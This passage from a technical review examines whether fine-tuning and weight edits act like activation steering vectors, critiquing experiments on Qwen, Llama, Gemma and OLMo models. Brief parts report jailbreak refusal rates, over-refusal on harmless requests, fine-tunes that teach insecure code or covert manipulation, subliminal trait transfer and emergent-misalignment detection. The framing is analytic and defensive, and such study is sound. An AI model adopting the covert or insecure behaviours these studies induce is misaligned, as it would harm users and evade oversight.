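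The paper compares the activation shift caused by the full recovery with the shifts caused by weight changes built from steps along the same recovery path. Averaged over three training runs, the cosine between the two shifts was 0.941 at the embedding (the vectors that enter the first layer), between 0.962 and 0.985 after each of the four layers, and 0.877 after the final normalisation. Weight changes from outside the recovery path gave significantly lower cosines, but the paper doesn't report their values.

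This is weaker evidence for the linear rule than the high cosines suggest, because the two weight changes being compared already overlap. Even a moderately nonlinear network would turn similar weight changes into similar activation shifts. A stricter test would compute the pushforward of the full recovery change and compare it with the activation shift that change actually produces.

Two shifts can also differ considerably despite a high cosine. Rescaling one to match the other as closely as possible still leaves an error of 17% of the other's length at a cosine of 0.985 and 48% at 0.877. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also report the share of each shift's squared length that lies along the recovery shift, but this is the square of the cosine, so it adds no evidence.

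They measured how the shifts vary between examples using the participation ratio, which equals *n* when the variation is spread evenly over *n* directions. The ratio was 1.7 at the embedding, 9.6 after the third layer and 11.4 after the final normalisation. A single steering vector would therefore miss more of the variation in the later layers than at the embedding.

### One gradient step as a steering vector

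Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko ran the test on a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using statements labelled true or false. They took one gradient step and measured the resulting mean activation shift at each layer. Separately, they built a contrastive steering vector from 80 pairs of true and false statements. The cosine similarity between this shift and the steering vector rose through the middle layers and peaked at about 0.58 at layers 19 and 20. Adding the gradient-induced shift to the unmodified model raised accuracy on held-out questions by up to 10 points, and its effect at different strengths closely followed that of the contrastive vector.

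They write that the gradient step used "no labels at all", but they do not state the loss or the target text. If the loss rewarded the correct answer after each statement, that answer was a label. If the loss was ordinary next-token prediction on true statements only, the choice of statements supplied the same information. A loss computed on both true and false statements, with no answers, would use no labels, but then it is unclear why its gradient should favour truth.

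This model's residual stream has 896 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in that space has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√896, or about 0.03, so a cosine of 0.58 is about 17 standard deviations from zero. But activation shifts are not random directions. If most shifts in this model lay in the same ten-dimensional subspace, whatever caused them, the standard deviation for unrelated shifts would be about 0.32, and 0.58 would be less than two standard deviations from zero.

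A gradient step on an unrelated task would be a stronger control, because its effect would pass through the same network and tend towards the same directions. If that step also gave a cosine near 0.5 with the true-false vector, most of the match would be unrelated to truth. A step on the same statements with shuffled labels would show how much of the match comes from the statements' format.

The match also depended on the learning rate. It appeared at 10⁻⁴ and collapsed at 10⁻³, as expected if the larger step left the linear regime. The pushforward of a gradient step is proportional to the learning rate, so its direction is the same at every rate, and in the linear regime the cosine should level off as the rate falls. But Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found good alignment only at the intermediate rate, 10⁻⁴. A weaker match at smaller rates would need another explanation, such as rounding error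 in a very small shift. Forward-mode differentiation, which needs no step size, could settle this.

The rise in accuracy also doesn't show that the model became better at telling true from false. A fixed vector pushes every answer in the same direction, which helps if the model gives one answer too often. For example, if a test has 50 questions whose answer is yes and 50 whose answer is no, and the model says yes to 45 of the first group and 30 of the second, its accuracy is 65%. If 15 of the 20 least confident yes answers are wrong, a constant push towards no that flips all 20 raises accuracy to 75%, although the model still ranks the questions in the same order by confidence in yes. A gradient step on labelled answers would tend to correct this kind of bias early. Separate accuracies for the two groups would show whether that happened here.

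### Steering vectors from selected random changes

In a second experiment, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko replaced the gradient step with random weight changes. They sampled many Gaussian changes, kept those that most improved task performance on one set of questions, and averaged the activation shifts these caused on a second set to get a steering vector. They chose the steering layer and strength on the first set and measured accuracy on a third. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length at the same layer.

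The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for all 14 tests. BoolQ appears twice for the two larger Qwen models because they were tested on two versions of it. The weight-change column gives the best result from a selected weight change before it was converted into a vector, and the last column gives the steering vector's average effect on other tasks.

| Model and task | Original accuracy (%) | Weight change | Steering vector | Random direction | Other tasks |
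|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, BoolQ | 59.0 | +4.7 | +10.7 | +5.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ARC-Easy | 69.3 | +1.6 | +4.1 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, HellaSwag | 42.0 | +2.3 | +2.7 | −6.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BoolQ | 72.3 | +3.1 | +6.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BoolQ | 72.7 | 0.0 | +5.5 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC-Easy | 92.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HellaSwag | 68.8 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
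| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 84.8 | 0.0 | +3.1 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 84.9 | 0.0 | +2.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 96.9 | +1.6 | 0.0 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HellaSwag | 73.0 | +1.6 | +3.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-7B, BoolQ | 77.0 | +2.1 | +1.2 | −3.9 | −17.0 |
| OLMo-7B, ARC-Easy | 79.3 | 0.0 | +2.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| OLMo-7B, HellaSwag | 53.1 | +2.1 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko write that the steering vector beat its random control in 9 of the 14 tests, but in their printed table it is ahead in all 14. It leads by more than two points in exactly nine, so they may have applied a threshold without stating it. If each test were a fair coin toss, nine or more wins would happen by chance about 21% of the time, and 14 wins about once in 16,000. The tests share models and tasks, so they are less independent than coin tosses.

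The paper doesn't give the number of test questions, but its accuracies are consistent with 256 for most tests, 512 for the smallest model and 384 for one BoolQ test. With these counts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 to 3 points, and eight of the 14 gains are below 3 points. The uncertainty of a gain also depends on how many answers changed. For example, a gain of 3.1 points on 256 questions is a net gain of eight correct answers. This is convincing if the vector corrected eight answers and made none wrong, but if it corrected 28 and made 20 wrong, the gain is little more than one standard error. The largest gain, 10.7 points, exceeds two standard errors however many answers changed, but a random direction of the same length gave more than half of that gain.

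The steering vector had a larger gain than the weight changes that produced it in 11 of the 14 tests, and in six of those the best weight change had no gain on the held-out questions. The vector may have done better because averaging several shifts cancels noise, or because its strength was tuned separately. Either way, its success in these tests is not evidence that it carries over a benefit from the weight change. The average shift from random, unselected weight changes would be a better control than a random direction in activation space, because it would isolate the effect of selection.

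Side effects were small on the two larger Qwen models, where the average score on other tasks never fell by more than 1.0 point. On OLMo-7B, the BoolQ vector raised the BoolQ score by 1.2 points, about three questions out of 256, and lowered scores on other tasks by an average of 17 points.

### Steering vectors computed from LoRA adapters

Kunda and colleagues started from larger and more deliberate weight changes. They trained LoRA adapters to make a model answer through elaborate analogies, use bullet points, or write in archaic, sophisticated language. GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 training answers in each style. They then computed one steering vector for each style from its adapter's average derivative.

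They generated 100 answers for each of the eight on/off combinations of the three styles, and trained classifiers to detect the styles. The adherence score is the share of answers that show a style when it is switched on, alone or with others. With steering at one layer, vectors from a plain sum of adapters scored 42.6% on average over three models, and vectors from HeRD-Merging, their method for combining adapters, scored 46.4%. The best of five other steering methods scored 30.3%, and ordinary contrastive vectors scored 27.4%.

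Most of this advantage came from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For each model, the table compares the average adherence of the HeRD-Merging vectors with that of the best other steering method and that of the merged adapters, which change the weights.

| Model | Merged adapters, all layers | Vectors, all layers | Vector, one layer | Best other method, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 81.2% | 64.7% | 25.4% |
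| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 35.4% | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 34.3% | 32.0% | 31.3% |

Comparing the first two columns shows how much of a known weight change's effect survives its conversion into fixed vectors. On Qwen, the vectors came fairly close to the weight change, but on the other two models they reached about half its score or less. The loss was greatest for analogies. On Mistral, the merged adapters produced analogies in 76.0% of the relevant answers, while the vectors produced them in 0.3%. On Gemma, the figures were 61.5% and 0.3%.

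Even half may overstate what the vectors preserved, since part of the score probably reflects what the models do without steering. One of the other steering methods had almost no effect on analogies but still scored 31% to 34% for bullet points on every model, which suggests that the models often use bullet points anyway.

The experiment does not identify the cause of the loss. An adapter trained at full strength may lie outside the linear regime, or the shift may vary too much between inputs for one vector to represent it. Kunda and colleagues scored the text but did not report the error in the activation shifts. Repeating the test with a separate derivative for each input would remove the averaging error and leave the error from curvature.

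Some of the adapter-derived vectors' advantage over contrastive vectors may come from a better strength rather than a better direction. Kunda and colleagues took the settings for other methods from the papers that introduced them, while the length of the adapter-derived vectors came from the adapters themselves. Plotting adherence against strength for both kinds of vector would separate the two effects.

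HeRD-Merging raised single-layer adherence by 9.3 points on Qwen, 1.8 on Mistral and 0.2 on Gemma, compared with simply summing the adapters. This fits the theory that lower curvature and less variation between inputs make fixed vectors more accurate. But the method also trains correction matrices for combinations of styles and turns them into extra steering vectors, which could explain the improvement. The scores don't separate single styles from combinations, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost when vectors are added.

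### Training the activation change

Adila and colleagues place a small adapter after each block of the model and train it on the task, as one would train a LoRA adapter. The activation changes are therefore learned, not computed from a weight change. The results show what activation changes can achieve, but not whether one could have predicted them from the weights.

Adila and colleagues tested four models on six sets of questions about reading, common sense, mathematics and long nested lists. Their rank-8 adapters have about 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights. The paper reports average accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, but its ICML 2026 abstract gives a range of 0.4% to 1.5%. The table shows the average gap to full fine-tuning for three of the models, in percentage points.

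| Model | LoRA | Adapter after each block | Fixed vector after each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The adapters beat LoRA on the two smallest models but not on Qwen3-4B, although LoRA had about ten times as many trainable parameters. The last column is more relevant to steering vectors, where fixed vectors trained at every layer scored 2.4 to 4.0 points below the input-dependent adapters. Part of that gap comes from size, since the adapters have more than ten times as many trainable parameters as the vectors. Rank-one adapters, which are much closer in size to the vectors, beat them on Gemma and Qwen but did slightly worse on Llama.

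Models with similar accuracy can behave differently. On BoolQ, full fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B reached 88.2% and the adapters 86.2%. Two models with these scores could disagree on anywhere from 2% to 25.6% of the questions. To find out whether the adapters learned the same activation shifts as fine-tuning, one would have to compare their shifts with the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations at each layer.

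Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and activation adapters together and measured the shift each produced at every layer of Llama-3.2-1B, using 100 prompts from Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. The two shifts were strongly correlated, as their analysis of early training predicted. When they forced the two adapters to write in perpendicular directions, the cosine between the shifts fell close to zero. These results support the claim that weight and activation changes tend to learn the same directions when they share a loss, but the researchers did not predict either shift from the other.

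The perpendicular version scored higher than unconstrained joint training in seven of nine model-task combinations. Compared with the best of the other methods, including full fine-tuning, it scored higher in three, the same in two and lower in four. Its lead was never more than 0.6 points, and on Winogrande with Llama it trailed a larger LoRA adapter by 5.0 points. The two kinds of change can express different functions in theory, but these results give only modest evidence that combining them helps in practice.

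### From a steering vector to a weight edit

Sun and colleagues work in the opposite direction with Steer2Edit, which turns steering vectors into rank-one weight edits. They tested it on refusing harmful requests, preferring true answers, and shortening a model's written reasoning, using two models for each goal. They also measured accuracy on unrelated tasks, because a strong intervention can produce the intended behavior by damaging the model.

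At the same accuracy on other tasks, the edits beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. They still lowered accuracy on other tasks. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 28.0%, while the refusal rate under attacks designed to defeat the model's safeguards rose from 49.9% to 88.2%. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.7%, while truthfulness rose from 40.3% to 53.1%.

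The edited model might refuse more harmful requests only because it refuses all requests more often. Sun and colleagues checked this on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with about 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When the edited and steered models both refused about 66% of these, the edited model refused harmful requests about 28 percentage points more often than the steered model. The original model already refused 60.1% of the harmless requests, so the edits added relatively few mistaken refusals.

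Steer2Edit's weight edits differ from the steering vector because the method also has to determine which inputs receive the shift. If the edits reproduced the vector's shift exactly, they would have had the same intended effect and the same side effects. These results therefore don't show that a steering vector and a weight edit are equivalent.

An ablation by Sun and colleagues shows that the same steering directions can do very different amounts of damage depending on which inputs receive the shift. The variant they tested made each edit respond to the average input of the attention head or neuron it changes, so the shift varied less between inputs. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, this variant had almost the same refusal rate as the standard method, 87.9%, but accuracy on other tasks fell to 21.8%. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced accuracy on other tasks from 62.7% to 25.3% and made the model less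 truthful. On Gemma-2-2B, the two versions performed about equally well.

The comparison with steering may still favour Steer2Edit somewhat. Sun and colleagues tuned three settings for the edits, starting with a grid of 125 combinations and refining it for each model and goal, but they tuned only the strength for the simplest steering method. A wider search is more likely to find a good compromise, although they chose the settings on separate validation data.

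## What finished fine-tunes show about activation shifts

In the experiments so far, researchers start from a weight change and work out its effect on the activations. They can also start from a finished fine-tune, run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, and subtract the original activations from the fine-tuned ones. If fine-tuning amounts to adding a steering vector, the differences should point in nearly the same direction on every input, and adding their average to the original model's activations should reproduce the new behaviour. This comparison needs no Jacobian and works for weight changes of any size. It can show that a fine-tune acts like adding a fixed vector, but not that the first-order approximation would have predicted that vector.

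### Adapters that write in one direction

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied fine-tunes that learn something their training examples only imply. The model was Gemma 3 12B, a language model with 12 billion weights. In one task, it learned to pick the risky option, or in another version the safe one, in invented scenarios that never labelled the options as risky or safe. It was then asked whether it tended to take risks. In another task, it learned distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and was then asked to identify the city. In a third, it learned to predict the outputs of a function with a meaningless codename, and was then asked to describe the function.

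Models with a LoRA adapter in only the best layer answered these follow-up questions at least as well as models with adapters in all layers, which almost completely failed on the city and function tasks. Wang and colleagues recorded the vector that each single-layer adapter adds at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Among the 780 pairs of vectors, the cosine was almost always close to 1 in absolute value. Training must have made the vectors nearly parallel, because the adapters had rank 64 and could have added vectors in 64 independent directions.

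Taking the absolute value of the cosine counts two shifts in opposite directions as a perfect match, even though they cancel in an average. Cosines also don't depend on length, so an adapter could add ten times as much at one token as at another without changing the cosine. The 40 tokens come from just two passages.

To test whether the direction produces the behaviour, Wang and colleagues estimated it from the adapter's shifts, using either their first principal component or their average after rescaling each shift to length 1. They set the vector's length to the average distance that the adapter moved activations along that direction. On the function task, adding this vector to the original model reproduced part of the adapter's effect, but less reliably. Since the direction of the adapter's shifts was nearly constant, the shortfall may arise because a fixed vector cannot vary the size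 of the shift.

Some of the directions also corresponded to recognisable words. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the vector from the safety fine-tune by the matrix that produces token scores, the highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The vectors for the city and function tasks produced no such words.

### Different vectors with the same effect

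Wang and colleagues also froze the model's weights and trained steering vectors directly. On these tasks, the vectors matched or outperformed the adapters. But they added the vectors only at positions chosen by hand, which were the last token before the answer in the risk task and the codename in the other two. Choosing the position by hand supplies some of the input-dependence that an adapter has to learn.

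For the city and function tasks, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with contrastive vectors, the obvious guess at what they should be. If "City 12345" stands for London, the contrastive vector is the average activation for "London" minus the activation for the codename. Steering with contrastive vectors also worked in early layers. A function's trained vector was no closer to its own contrastive vector than to those of other functions. By comparison, the shift from Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's single gradient step had a cosine similarity of up to 0.58 with a contrastive vector, though on a different model and task.

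Five training runs on the same function, differing only in random seed, also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. Many weight changes can produce the same activation shift, and here several different shifts led to much the same behaviour. It is therefore misleading to speak of *the* steering vector for a fine-tune, even when a particular vector works well.

Vectors with low cosines between them could still have a common cause. Suppose every trained vector is the sum of a useful part of length 1, which is the same each time, and a part of length 3 that points in a random direction and has no effect on the behaviour. The cosine between two such vectors is about 0.1, although the same part produces the behaviour in both. Averaging five of them would raise the cosine with the useful part from 0.32 to 0.60. If this explanation is right, the average should work about as well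 as any one of the five, even though it is only about half as long.

### Models that describe their own habits

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to whether a model can describe habits it learned in fine-tuning. They trained a Gemma model with nine billion weights to take financial risks, a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights to write insecure code, and a Gemma model with 27 billion weights to steer another player into saying a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". Each adapter had rank one and changed a single matrix. The table gives the share of held-out answers that counted as self-aware.

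| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one adapter | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Main direction of the adapter's shifts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-one adapter can write in only one direction, so the second row mainly tests whether the amount it writes has to vary between inputs. A constant amount did nearly as well, and the largest drop was nine points, on insecure code.

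Bozoukov and colleagues trained copies of the Qwen model on either risky choices or insecure code. As a control, they steered the models trained on each task with vectors from the other, and only 10% to 22% of answers counted as self-aware. The cosines between the two sets of vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and removing the overlapping part from the vectors barely changed their effect. These models therefore had no general direction for self-awareness.

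A steering vector can also easily influence the answers to these questions. One question asks whether the model prefers risk or safety and requires a one-word answer, so a vector that only makes words about risk more likely would score well even if the model had no self-knowledge.

### Traces on unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds a nearly constant vector, the vector should show up even on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it in 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong instructions for baking cakes. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats.

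Minder and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations halfway through the layers, separately for each of the first five token positions, and then translated each average into tokens. At the best position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tune.

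They also gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. With five test prompts, it identified the broad topic for 91% of the fine-tunes. Without the activation differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model made it write text that resembled its training data, even in reply to unrelated requests. This amplifies a change the model already has, so it doesn't show that adding the same vector to the original model would create the behaviour.

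Minder and colleagues ran a more informative test by removing the shift from three small models that had learned false facts. They reset the activation's component along the average difference to its value in the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data much more than resetting components along differences between random pairs of activations. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss for the Qwen and Llama models and slightly raised it for the Gemma model, about as much as resetting along the random differences did. The constant shift therefore helped all three models predict their fine-tuning data but made two of them worse at predicting ordinary text.

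Such comparisons also need a check for false positives. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which presents a method for finding features that differ between two models, reports that the method found no such features when comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. But identical copies have identical activations, so a fine-tune on varied data would be a harder test.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

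In subliminal learning experiments, researchers know in advance which shift to look for. They take two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. They give the teacher an instruction such as "You love cats" and have it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tune the student on those lists without the instruction, and the student often comes to prefer cats too.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the mean activation shift that the instruction causes in the teacher and the shift that fine-tuning causes in the student, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. The two shifts became closely aligned over the first 1,000 training steps. When a student was trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity between its shift and the instructed teacher's stayed at about 0.1.

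Adding the student's shift to the original model significantly raised its preference for the trait. Resetting the component along that shift in the student removed more than half of the preference. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that for Qwen neither test accounts for the whole effect.

The tendency to learn a fixed vector also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues observed it with low-rank adapters and Adam, which, like AdamW, scales the step for each weight separately. With full fine-tuning, the students did not acquire the preferences, although students of a teacher with an added steering vector still picked up that vector, more weakly and less consistently. Plain gradient descent failed as well, apparently because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates.

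Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found a fixed vector in only some students. Using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they biased teachers with either an instruction or a steering vector. When they used a steering vector, the similarity between that vector and the student's mean activation shift peaked sharply at the layer where the teacher had been steered. Students of instructed teachers showed no such peak at any layer, even when they acquired the preference at least as strongly. Training a steering vector directly on the instructed teacher's numbers also failed.

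The choice of comparison vector may explain part of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the same instruction that biased the teacher, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests to talk about different animals. An instructed teacher's students could therefore have learned a fixed shift in a direction other than that of Hadley and Gultepe's vector. However, that would not explain why training a vector directly failed. The two studies also used different models and measured the shifts at different token positions, so a replication with both vectors on one model would be useful.

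### Reasoning with fixed vectors alone

Solving a mathematics problem is a harder test for a fixed vector than expressing a preference for cats, because a written solution can run to hundreds of tokens that depend on the problem. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the original weights and trained one steering vector per layer with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. This leaves about 131,000 trainable parameters in Llama 3.1 8B instead of eight billion.

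The table compares the vectors with training all the weights and with a rank-4 LoRA adapter. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved in GSM8K (school word problems) or MATH (harder problems) after training on problems from the same set.

| Model and problems | Original | All weights | LoRA | Vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 79.9 |
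| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 24.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.4 | 50.8 |

The vectors recovered between 80% and 116% of the gain from training all the weights. They fell 5 to 7 points short in five of the eight cases, and LoRA closed more than half of that gap in four of those cases.

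Some of these gains probably have little to do with reasoning. The reward counts an answer only if the model puts it in a marked box, and two of the original models scored around 1%, most likely because they rarely used the box. A constant activation shift can easily teach a format. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a better test because it already solved 66% of the GSM8K problems, and the vectors matched full training on that model.

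In the follow-up *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

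They also followed the shift from each vector through the later layers. One layer later, the shift still pointed in much the same direction at every token, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to its average. Further on, it became less uniform and was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at those layers, so successful vectors at different layers are not one direction carried forward. The choice of direction within a layer still affected accuracy in the two layers tested. When the researchers retrained the vectors at layers 14 and 15 and required them to be perpendicular to the originals, neither matched the original's accuracy.

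*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. Steering vectors fitted to a model trained by reinforcement learning raised the original model's PickScore, an estimate of how much people would like its images, by 1.416 points. Random vectors of the same lengths, used as a control, lowered it by 4.704. A LoRA adapter of the same size had no detectable advantage over the steering vectors.

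### Predicting the shift before training

A vector extracted from a finished fine-tune can't be used to predict that fine-tune's effects in advance. Persona vectors may allow earlier prediction. A persona vector is a contrastive steering vector that compares prompts telling the model to display a character trait with prompts telling it to suppress the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that work from 2025 showed that these vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces.

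*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tests several predictions based on a model's internals, using OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The predicted changes in the model's values generally correlated positively with the actual changes, even for narrow training data whose effect was not obvious in advance. A positive correlation helps in ranking datasets by risk, but it doesn't mean that the predicted sizes of the changes are accurate.

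Blank and colleagues made a more specific prediction about subliminal learning. For 16 animals, they measured how strongly the teacher's vector changed the original Qwen model's preferences, and found a correlation of 0.75 with the preferences that students acquired. The vectors for four animals had no steering effect, and no student learned to prefer those animals. Peacocks were an exception, because their vector steered strongly but students learned the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two. But the method requires the teacher's instruction, which someone auditing a suspicious dataset wouldn't have.

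Hadley and Gultepe looked for the teacher's vector using only the original model and the data. In data from steered teachers, they found that the average gradients correlated with the vector, but they found no such correlation in the activations. This fits the first-order account, in which the gradient determines how training first moves the model, while the activations only show how the model represents the text before training.

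Researchers can also predict some effects without looking inside the model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that, across fine-tunes, the rate at which a persona appears in one kind of answer often predicts the rate in another after a simple rescaling. This approach requires a finished fine-tune to test and gives no information about the activations.

### When a weight direction generalises further

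Fierro and Roger test weight changes and activation changes for the same trait in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and another copy to show the opposite. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's to get a direction in weight space, which they then add to or subtract from a model's weights at a chosen strength.

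This weight direction often generalised further than activation steering: it controlled behaviour on less familiar prompts before it damaged the model's general abilities. On flattery, the advantage was greater for the content of the answers than for their tone. A weight direction and an activation vector for the same trait are therefore not equivalent in practice.

The result is consistent with the exact correspondence for a single input, because a fixed vector omits any part of the activation shift that varies with the input. This omission may explain why the weight direction does better on unfamiliar prompts. But Fierro and Roger derived their activation vectors from contrasting prompts, not from the weight change, so the vectors may also have pointed in a different direction. Steering with the mean activation shift caused by the weight direction would separate these explanations.

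Fierro and Roger also present preliminary evidence that a weight direction for "evil" can reveal emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The weight changes from harmful fine-tunes tended to be more similar to this direction, and comparing them doesn't require a prompt on which the model misbehaves.

### Matching behaviour without matching activations

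Two interventions can produce the same answers through different internal computations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether a successful steering vector recreates the activations that a model produces by itself. The prompts contained ten worked examples, with the answers either correct or shuffled so that they no longer demonstrated the task. Llama translated words from English to Spanish, and Qwen changed verbs from the present to the past tense.

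The steering vector came from attention outputs on correct prompts. The researchers added it in one layer, at the final token of a shuffled prompt, and measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer. They scored the effect on a scale where copying the correct prompt's activations into that layer and every later one counts as 1.

| Change at the final token of a shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
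|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the steering vector at tuned length | 0.544 | 0.824 |

Copying the model's own activation into a single layer had almost no effect. The steering vector worked only at its tuned length, which was 77 times the typical difference between correct and shuffled activations in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. The vector therefore improved the answers without recreating the activation that normally accompanies them.

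In Llama, four other vectors of the same length had little effect or made the answers worse. In Qwen, large shifts in several directions worked. Three vectors built from other prompt differences or another task scored between 0.61 and 0.67, higher than the task's own vector, while a random one scored 0.175.

Shih and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a Qwen model they had fine-tuned to track a hidden value while following a series of moves. Editing the activations that represent this value made the model continue from the new value 80% of the time. A steering vector produced the desired next value 64% of the time, but the typical cosine between the two changes was only 0.25.

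These experiments cover one translation or grammar task per model, at one token position, and their steering vectors did not come from fine-tunes. They still show what a study of fine-tunes has to measure. Wang and colleagues' extracted vectors pass one part of the test because they match the adapter's average shift in length. The reasoning vectors could have any length and direction that earned the reward, so their accuracy alone is not evidence that full training produces the same activations.

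### Why narrow training data favour a single direction

Minder and colleagues attribute the constant shift to how similar the training documents are. If every document is about baking, a model can lower its loss on all of them by making words about baking more likely everywhere, and adding a constant vector is enough to do that.

The mean activation shift can account for a smaller share of the change when fine-tuning covers more varied subjects. Suppose fine-tuning covers ten subjects equally and shifts the activations on each subject by a vector of length 1, with the ten vectors perpendicular to one another. The mean shift then has a length of 0.32 and accounts for a tenth of the average squared shift, whereas with one subject it would account for all of it.

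Minder and colleagues tested the explanation by adding ordinary web text to 40,000 synthetic documents. As few as 4,000 web samples weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000, the AI investigator could no longer reliably identify the topic in any setting. The Llama model learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, but the decline was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore acquire much the same knowledge without such a conspicuous shift.

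Most of the fine-tunes in which researchers have found a single direction had one theme, and many also used low-rank adapters or changed only one layer. Researchers choose such cases because they take little compute to train and are easy to check, but these features also make a fixed vector more likely to work. When Minder and colleagues applied their method to models with broad chat training, they found little or no trace of the training in the average activation differences.

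## Whether the useful directions stay the same as training continues

A direction measured at one checkpoint is useful later only if it still matters after the weights have changed. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested this by making models forget a task, then comparing the path the weights took during relearning with directions measured beforehand.

### Forgetting a task and recovering it

After learning several tasks, the model trains on one alone until it forgets another, and then briefly on the original mixture. The weight change during this last stage is the recovery displacement, Δ. If each task had its own fixed subspace of weight space, the forgotten task's subspace should contain most of Δ. The score for a candidate subspace is the share of Δ's squared length that lies inside it.

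In the synthetic transformer, the task-gradient subspace turned quickly during recovery. Its overlap with the subspace at the forgotten checkpoint fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17 in 100 steps. This overlap is still far above chance, but close to the 0.11 that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found between the subspaces of different tasks at a single checkpoint.

They repeated the experiment with LoRA adapters on two small language models. DistilGPT-2 learned to sort digits and to do modular addition, and GPT-2 learned to reverse and to sort. Recovery took 50 steps. Each model had three runs, and the table gives averages over all six. The last column comes from a separate test, discussed below, in which gradient descent was restricted to the subspace.

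| Subspace | Share of Δ inside it | Accuracy gain when descent stays inside it |
|---|---|---|
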